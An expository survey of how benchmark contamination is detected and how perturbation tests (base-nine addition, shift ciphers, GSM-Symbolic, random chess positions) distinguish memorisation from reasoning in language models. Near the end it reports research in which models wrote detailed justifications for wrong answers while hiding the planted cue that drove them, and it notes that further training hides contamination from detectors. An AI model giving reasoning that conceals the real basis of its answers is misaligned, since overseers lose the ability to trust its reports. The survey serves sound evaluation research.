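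The line between training problems that are equivalent to a test problem and those that are practice for it is blurred. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of equivalents includes training problems that are more general than the test problem, but someone who has learned to solve a general problem has usually learned something worth knowing.

### Searching the training text

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings that also appear in the test. With GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words, and with GPT-4, runs of 50 characters. Such a search finds copies of Jack's problem but misses Maria's, which shares no long run of words with Jack's.

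Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for texts similar in meaning to test items. They used a model that turns each text into a vector, with similar texts close together, and applied it to 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. A Gemini model then judged whether the training examples near each test item were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. They also tested the filters that developers had described in recent model releases on these pairs of test items and duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

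The judge was more likely to miss a duplicate than to flag a pair wrongly. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other. The true share for CodeForces is therefore probably above 76%.

Some developers now search by meaning too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check covers only the tasks a team adds itself, not the data the model was trained on earlier.

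Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so some search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, searched the web for the start of each of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. But a question can be on the web without being in a model's training data, and developers also train on private data that no search engine covers.

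### Asking the model to fill in what is missing

Reddy M and Karmakar also looked for signs of memorisation in the behaviour of six models. In one task, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to restore the hidden text. A model can work out a right answer, but the wording of a wrong one is fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it. In the other task, they hid the longest word in the question. On average, the models showed at least one of the two signs on 72.5% of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar took this as strong evidence that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions.

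That conclusion is too strong because it assumes the chance of guessing a hidden word is almost zero, as if the model picked at random from its whole vocabulary. Anyone can complete "Which organ pumps blood around the human ___?" without having seen it before. Finding out how much of the 72.5% was guessing would have required running the same tasks on questions written after the models' training. The testing itself may also have been flawed. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answered only 29% of the unaltered questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

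Even a well-designed completion test can miss reworded items. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, that the model's developers had confirmed training on. They gave the model the first 40% of each problem's text. With 16 attempts per problem, it reached the right answer for 38.6% of the problems. When the problems were reworded but kept the same numbers, this fell to 19.1%.

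### Comparing token probabilities

Training lowers the penalty −log p on a model's training text, so the model should give unusually high probabilities to the tokens of an item it has seen. But a predictable sentence gets high probabilities even if the model has never seen it. One remedy is to test whether the model gives higher probabilities to the benchmark's tokens than to those of similar items it cannot have seen.

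This works only if the two sets of items are otherwise alike, and such a comparison set is hard to find. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three statistical methods on 25 models, and the methods gave the correct verdict in only 201 of 335 cases. The method just described worked with a closely matched comparison set but raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style. Another method generates its own comparison texts, but a benchmark contains too few items to train it well. The third checks whether showing the model other items from the same benchmark helps it predict the next one, since a model that has already trained on the benchmark should gain little. It gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data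 are still the most reliable evidence.

Rewording also weakens these methods, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). In Lan and colleagues' test of one method, the contamination score for MATH on Qwen2.5-Math fell from 0.73 to 0.19 after rewording. Later training can also hide contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues found that ten detection methods became less accurate after further reinforcement learning, even though the contaminated models kept their inflated scores. When the contamination came in a final round of training on written solutions, most methods did little better than chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions. Failure to detect contamination in a current reasoning model is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the answers.

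### Cutting off the written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps may solve a problem whether or not it has memorized the answer, so Lan and colleagues test models without the steps. If a model's weights are public, they start its reply with words that introduce the final answer, which forces it to give the answer immediately. They then repeat the test with new wording and new numbers. For instance, the problem about Jack's six books becomes one about Emily's five notebooks, in a stack 15 inches high with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer changes from 160 to 270. A model that can do such calculations without writing out steps should do equally well on both versions, but one that has memorized the original answers should do worse on the new version.

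The table shows how often two models answered correctly without writing out steps. Both had trained on the MATH problems in this test, but GSM1k, a set of school problems, appeared too late for either to have trained on it.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 49.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, reworded, same numbers | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| MATH, reworded, new numbers | 31.3% | 20.4% |
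| GSM1k, original | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| GSM1k, reworded, new numbers | 22.2% | 18.3% |

Part of the advantage remained after rewording, which is why this method can detect soft contamination when the others fail. On GSM1k, changing the numbers made no significant difference. Lan and colleagues convert the gap between original and altered problems into a confidence score, which is 0.5 with no evidence of contamination and approaches 1 as the evidence grows. A gap so large that it would arise by chance only 1% of the time gives a score of about 0.89. The score is an upper limit on what the data support, and it assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test.

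The method requires altered problems that are as hard as the originals, and Lan and colleagues' way of producing them works only for questions with numbers. Testers usually cannot write the start of a commercial model's reply, so they have to ask the model not to reason first. This may stop working as developers train models more heavily to reason before answering. The method also detects only a direct link from question to answer, so it could miss a model that has memorised how to solve a problem but not the result.

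### How much exposure changes a score

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers have to control what a model sees. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 groups of programming tasks that cannot be solved by skill alone. Each task lacks one value, which the model must choose from four candidates, and the correct choice is recorded only in a private list. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. The copies that had not seen the answers scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The gains were small even though the training data repeated each answer dozens of times, so a model can see an answer often and still get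 it wrong. The gains also depend on the settings of the experiment, so researchers cannot simply subtract them from scores on another benchmark.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied tests that require a model to write a whole solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch, mixing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped at around 100. When the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, scores fell to nearly zero, the level of models trained without the test set.

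Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a memorised solution is fragile because the model has to reproduce it token by token. If the model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but divided those of heavily contaminated ones by as much as 40. But their models were tiny and could do almost no mathematics, so only memorisation could raise their scores. A larger model might learn a method from the same text.

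Spiesberger and colleagues used a larger model, the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. They trained it further on copies or equivalents of the questions in half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. In MuSR, one of the benchmarks, the model has to draw conclusions from stories such as murder mysteries.

| Extra training | MuSR, practised half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, practised half | MBPP, other half |
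|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Equivalents | 86–88% | 86–88% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on stories it had not practised as on those it had, so it must have learned more than individual answers. But it did no better on another set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that the gain does not extend to related benchmarks is weak, since the model scored close to chance on the other puzzles both before and after training. Training on equivalents did not help on ZebraLogic. Training on texts that were only close in topic to the test items did not produce these gains.

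They then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and mixed equivalents of the items in half of MuSR into ordinary training data at that rate. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did with clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the result shows what would happen if MuSR items were as common in training text as simple Python exercises are.

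Lan and colleagues found that training on reworded problems from half of an olympiad mathematics benchmark did not change scores on the other half. MuSR's stories are probably more alike than olympiad problems are, so training on some of the stories helps more with the rest.

### Tests that are newer than the model

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by using questions that did not exist during training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. To check that harder problems would not explain a drop in models' scores, they gave people 15 minutes to solve as many as they could. People solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five,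 people were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Some models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the developer had removed test problems from the training data for that model alone, and inferred that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. A model that answers 95% of new problems correctly can gain little from having seen some of the old ones.

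A drop in accuracy on new problems doesn't prove contamination. One of the models with the largest drops gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability, so it had probably not memorised the problems. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems instead. Developers can also inflate their score on a benchmark by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it.

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on these problems soon after each contest. They compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a contest for strong American school students, using human contestants' results to adjust for changes in difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results, which suggests that those problems were in their training data. The gap was much smaller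 for HMMT, a less prominent contest.

A recent date does not guarantee that a problem is new to the model. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though mostly of the easier ones. GPT-5 averaged 91% on four contests from the first half of 2025, but OpenAI released the model that August, so it could have seen the problems before the test. A tester also has to block web access, or the model may find the answer during the test.

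Contests also have few problems. On 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming, GPT-5 scored 55%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That margin treats the four attempts at each problem as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about how GPT-5 would do on other problems.

LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It runs the code that models write and keeps collecting new problems, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training ended. Later models may train on these problems, however. SWE-bench has the same weakness because it uses old bug reports from public software projects.

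### When practice counts as learning

Practice on a type of task can explain much of models' apparent progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point.

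Memorised test items probably don't explain newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, which were not multiple choice, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this kind of practice as malpractice. Unequal practice makes comparisons between models unfair, so they give all models the same practice before testing them. But a single model that has practised school mathematics and can now solve new school problems has learned school mathematics, as a pupil does by working through exercises. The objection to verbatim copies does not apply, because the model did not need to have seen those particular problems to solve them.

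Whether practice undermines a capability claim depends on how much the claim covers. If a developer says that a model can solve murder mysteries like those in MuSR, improvement on MuSR stories it hasn't practised on supports the claim, however the model achieved it. To support the broader claim that the model can reason, the improvement must also extend to other kinds of reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend testing a related benchmark alongside the main one. In their experiments, training on equivalents of MBPP problems also raised scores on HumanEval, a different set of programming exercises, from 55% to 67%. This looks like learning to program, even though the training data counted as contaminated.

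Spiesberger and colleagues also consider a more basic objection, that developers may not need models to generalise far if they can train them on all common tasks. A model trained on everything its users ask for is useful even if it would fail at anything else. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but reply that people should then say openly that test and training data overlap, and that being able to do the common tasks may not mean being able to do new ones.

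## Does success survive when the problem is changed?

Altering a problem that a model already solves can help show whether the model has learned a method it can use elsewhere or can only do the tasks it has practised. Harding and Sharadin use such perturbation tests to decide whether a model is trying to add.

A good test checks both that a model gives the same answer when a problem is reworded and that it changes its answer when the problem's meaning changes. Both checks are needed because a model can easily pass either one alone.

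In base ten, for example, 27 + 62 is 89, and it should still be 89 if someone asks for "62 more than 27". In base nine, the answer should change to 100. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In the units column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives 100. We can check this by converting to base ten, where the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9. A model that still answers 89 has not followed the instruction, since base nine has no digit 9. But the tester has to choose the numbers carefully. The sum 23 + 34 is 57 in both bases, because no column reaches nine, so a model can get it right by adding in base ten.

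### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 counterfactual tasks, each of which follows the same general procedure as a familiar task but changes a rule that people normally take for granted. A model should do about equally well on both versions if its procedure is general, and worse on the changed one if its procedure works only under the usual rules. Because a model might also fail by misunderstanding the new rule, they added an easier question to check for this, such as which number comes after a given one in base nine.

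The table shows how GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did on two-digit addition when it wrote out its steps. The last column gives its score on the easier question.

| Base | Addition, no solved examples | Addition, 16 solved examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

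When given no solved examples, GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarely used. How often people use a base evidently mattered more than how close it is to ten.

The programming task used an invented language called ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. Item 4 of "qrstu" is therefore "u" in Python but "t" in ThonPy. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of the programs under Python's rules and 24.8% under ThonPy's, although it got 90.9% of the simple check questions right. In chess, it correctly judged whether a four-move opening was legal 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, this fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 could still always say where those pieces stood.

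GPT-4's accuracy fell less on logic problems, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. They suspect that this change was too easy to undo. If they replaced "dogs" with "headphones" throughout, a model could change the word back and solve the original problem.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual rules. But on most tasks the models still beat guessing under the changed rules, and models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore reject the either-or in their title, "Reasoning or Reciting?", and think that the two can coexist.

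### Common and rare ciphers

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, and the reader moves each one back. With a shift of 3, FDW decodes to CAT. Someone who can decode one shift should be able to decode any other, but some shifts are much more common than others in online text. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and tutorials often start with 1.

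*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted from this that models trained on online text would do better on the common shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the test sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it produced a plausible English sentence that had little to do with the letters: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

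The same contrast appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It correctly multiplied by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33% of the time, but never correctly multiplied by 7/5 and added 31. Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.

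The same group repeated some of these tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks compared. For example, it scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. These results are a big change from GPT-4's.

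Differences are hard to detect when a model gets nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder for o1. When the words to be sorted all began with "i", so that o1 had to look past the first letter, it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it decoded shift ciphers with unlikely messages, it did better with a shift of 13 than with 12. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% to 92% across messages of different probability. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare version of a task, as it did for second-letter acronyms. McCoy and colleagues see these differences as traces of next-word prediction, which was probably also part of o1's training. But needing more work on an unusual task is compatible with having a general method for it.

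### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Apple. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave 50 versions of a 100-question test, with each question requiring the same steps in every version. The new numbers stayed in a similar range to the old ones so that the arithmetic would not get harder.

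All the models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on average on the altered questions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Contamination may explain some of the drop, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

They also emphasise how much each model's score varied between the 50 versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and they argue that a pupil who really understood the mathematics would not vary like this. But any model that makes mistakes will vary somewhat. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points above the worst. The spread therefore shows little more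 than that the model sometimes makes mistakes. The lower average with new numbers is better evidence that it had learned something specific to the original questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then made the problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding another that gives a 25% discount on bills over $10 changes it to $18. Models' accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time. If every step carried the same risk of error, each extra step would reduce accuracy slightly less than the one before, so the growing losses need another explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest pattern matching, but they note that a clause need not add exactly one step. The discount clause, for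 example, adds both a comparison and a percentage calculation.

GSM-Symbolic reports that accuracy fell for every model tested when math problems included an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by over 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and o1-preview also declined significantly. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant detail, generally did not help the stronger models, though it helped some weaker ones a lot.

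Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi answers don't support so strong a conclusion. Both models doubled 44 correctly and got every later sum right. Their mistake was to treat the small kiwis as relevant, probably because, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, the problems in training data contain only the information needed to solve them. A model that has learned this habit from school problems will be unreliable on real ones, which are full of irrelevant facts. But it still works through steps, even though its way of choosing them is faulty.

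Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning*, tested this explanation on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. They wrote a control version of each problem, replacing the distracting sentence with a harmless one that had the same length and mentioned the same number. They then took problems that the model solved with the harmless sentence but failed with the distracting one, and copied internal activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying it at an early layer restored the right answer's probability, but by layer 36 of 80 this no longer worked. Other experiments indicated that the model selects which operations to perform in this part of the network. Strengthening 134 components there corrected 51% of the failures, while strengthening a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere corrected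 19%. Qu and Gomes conclude that the distraction corrupts the model's plan but does not cause its reasoning to break down altogether. The 19% also suggests that the model only narrowly failed many of these problems.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Researchers can estimate how familiar a chess position is to a model without seeing its training data, because databases record millions of games. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves on each side, and none of these were in the database. For the rest, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

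The rules for moving are the same in all of these positions, so a player who has mastered the rules should make legal moves in every one. The table shows how often OpenAI models proposed an illegal move.

| Model and reasoning setting | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
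| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Newer models from other companies showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the known openings and 51.6% of the positions with randomly placed pieces. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%, though the second drops to 54.3% when replies that hit a length limit are excluded.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that models fail to generalise. They also scored each move by how much value it lost, as judged by a chess program and measured in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 per move in known openings and 299, about the value of a knight, when the pieces were placed randomly.

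They conclude that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because the gap widened when GPT-5 did more of it. With minimal reasoning, its loss was about 16 times as high on the randomly placed pieces as in the known openings, and with moderate reasoning it was about 25 times as high. But the extra reasoning lowered both losses, from roughly 850 to 299 on the random boards and from about 51 to 12 in the openings. The ratio rose only because the loss fell by a larger factor in the openings. Even Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned only by playing itself, lost about 14 times as much in its worst set of positions as in its best, so a large ratio doesn't require memorised human games.

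Besides being unfamiliar, the random boards put the player to move in check far more often than the known openings do (54% against 0.4%), and a player in check has to deal with that first. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check but only 0.9% of those where it was not. It made none in the 500 positions reached by random moves, which it could hardly have memorised. So GPT-5 could apply the rules for moving pieces in almost any position, but it often overlooked a check or responded to it illegally. Check is part of the rules, so this is a real failure, but it is much narrower than a general inability to apply the rules in unfamiliar positions.

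The gaps are much wider when models don't reason enough. At the minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 broke the rules in about a fifth of the positions reached by random moves, and GPT-4o broke them in about half of the random boards where it was not in check. Any claim that GPT-5 can play legal chess therefore needs to specify how much reasoning the model gets. The coding models showed a similar weakness when researchers swapped the meanings of familiar keywords.

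### What a drop in score means

A changed problem may be harder than the original. In one task, Wu and colleagues asked language models to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues add that needing the extra step could be a sign of having learned the tune in only one key. Base-nine addition is also arguably harder than base-ten addition, because its sums have slightly more digits on average.

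Rewording a problem can also make it harder to read without changing the calculation it requires. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same school math problems in 11 languages. They cut off the written reasoning at various points and made the model answer. The largest model's score, averaged over these points, was 0.75 out of 1 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. The arithmetic was the same in both languages, so the lower score in Swahili does not necessarily mean that the model couldn't do it.

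People may lose accuracy on changed problems too. Wu and colleagues think people might do worse on their tasks when time is limited but could succeed with enough time to reason and check. However, they had no human results for their tasks, and Pleiss and colleagues had none for their chess positions. The nearest evidence Pleiss and colleagues offer is a study in which novice and expert chess players looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. Both groups were slower with letters but made errors less than 1% of the time with either notation. This suggests that people who know a rule can apply it in an unfamiliar form, though the task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded random board.

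Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and treat sensitivity to small changes as evidence that a model's reasoning is not formal. If "formal" means that the steps never vary with irrelevant details, then a single wrong answer about kiwis shows that a model falls short, but the same standard would disqualify most people. If we use a weaker standard that allows for slips and bad habits, we need to look at the whole pattern of errors. The table below shows what three explanations predict.

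| Change to the test | Stored answers | General method with random slips | Method practised mainly on familiar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same steps | Large drop | No drop | Little or no drop |
| Rare rule, same number of steps | Drop to almost zero | No drop | Partial drop |
| More steps, equally familiar | No consistent effect | Gradual drop | Gradual drop |
| Solved examples of the rare rule, with other numbers | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |

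GPT-4's addition fits the last column best. Random slips cannot explain why it scored 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. If the risk of error per step were constant, a base-nine sum would need about 50 times as many steps as a base-ten sum to produce that gap. Stored answers cannot explain the results either, because GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base ten, and there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Sixteen solved examples also raised its base-nine score to 88.4%, although they did not contain the answers to the test sums. Wu and colleagues stress that some of the gap remained, but a system that could only recall stored answers would have gained very little from the examples.

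Shift ciphers can separate practice from difficulty even better, because the most common shift also takes the most work. A reader can undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward instead of 25 back, so a shift of k takes at most min(k, 26 − k) moves per letter. This is highest at 13, the shift forum users favour. A model that works through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should therefore do worst at 13. For example, at 99% accuracy per move, it would decode a seven-letter word 81% of the time with a shift of 3 (21 moves) but only 40% with a shift of 13 (91 moves). A model that relies on what it has seen most often should instead do best at 13.

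Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, ran this experiment on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, using seven-letter words and all 25 shifts. When the models wrote out the decoding one letter at a time, accuracy generally fell as the number of moves grew and rose again between shifts of 20 and 25, as we would expect if they were following a method but sometimes slipping. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, and GPT-4 did much better when the hidden word was common, like "mariner", than when it was nonsense, like "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined memorisation with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. Part of what they call memorisation may be knowing by heart which letter replaces which at a shift of 13, as people know their times tables, and such knowledge is compatible with using a method.

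Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, and it scored almost perfectly. So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic needed for every shift but did not do it reliably with letters. Testing it only on letters would have underestimated its arithmetic, and its failures on letters would not have shown up in a test that used only numbers.

For chess, Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare positions that match the familiar ones in material and number of legal moves, and giving the random boards to people. The human results would help most in judging GPT-5's moves when it is in check. If people who know the rules almost never move illegally on those boards, GPT-5 has a gap in its mastery of chess that they do not have. If people also move illegally about one time in five, GPT-5's illegal moves are no evidence that it lacks the general grasp of the rules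 that people have.

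## What do written reasoning and internal workings reveal?

Changing a problem shows whether a model's method carries over to new cases, but it reveals the method only indirectly. Models that reason before they answer seem to offer more direct evidence, since they write out their steps. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that researchers should judge reasoning by these steps and not by final answers alone. Their proposal works only if the written steps are the ones that produce the model's answer.

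### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects an input to an output. They find the idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to look for others to put between them. Nobody can fix the steps of such a search in advance, because each step, like the decision to stop, depends on the result of the previous one.

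In a well-known number game, the player starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. The obvious way to find out how many steps a game takes is to play it. From 6 the numbers run 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight steps. Starting from 26 takes ten steps, but starting from 27 takes 111.

A language model has trouble playing a long game without writing down the steps. Its network has a fixed number of layers (42 in Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example), and it produces each token in a single pass through them. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can follow one another in a single pass, whether the game takes eight steps or 111. The model can get around this limit by writing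 down each step. Once it has written 82 after 27, the next pass starts again at the first layer with 82 in its input, and only has to halve it.

Nwadike and colleagues cite theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, according to which a single pass through a network of this kind is not expected to solve problems that require more successive steps as the input gets longer. But an idealised network that can write t tokens can imitate any calculation that takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, t steps. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that an experiment that always allows a model exactly three or five written steps cannot test reasoning in their sense.

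This argument does not apply to addition. A circuit whose parts each take many inputs can compute all the carries in a sum at once, so it does not need more layers to add longer numbers. A model may therefore be able to add without writing any steps. The text-trained models that Baeumel and colleagues tested did this on three-digit sums.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorisation, which is near-exact recall, and from what they call comprehension, which is answering from learned associations. When a multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go to be around people, a model can pick the right option just by associating "people" with "populated areas". They also say that a model that has seen only three school word problems may have to reason about the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory. This is a difficulty for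 their own proposal, because both models could write the same correct steps and depend on them equally, in which case examining the steps would not show which model reasons and which merely comprehends.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning without requiring grounding. They ask that the reasoning steps be valid, meaning correct and consistent with one another, and faithful, meaning that the model relied on them to reach its answer. Some researchers hold that a system can reason only if it has an internal model of the world. Nwadike and colleagues reply that this view confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. In mathematics and logic puzzles, explicit rules supply everything the computation needs.

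### When the steps omit the reason for the answer

A reader can often check whether steps are valid but usually cannot see whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres long. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Every step is valid, but the model may have recalled from textbooks that 5 and 12 go with 13, and then written the derivation that usually accompanies them.

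Researchers look for unfaithful steps by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In an early experiment from 2023, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

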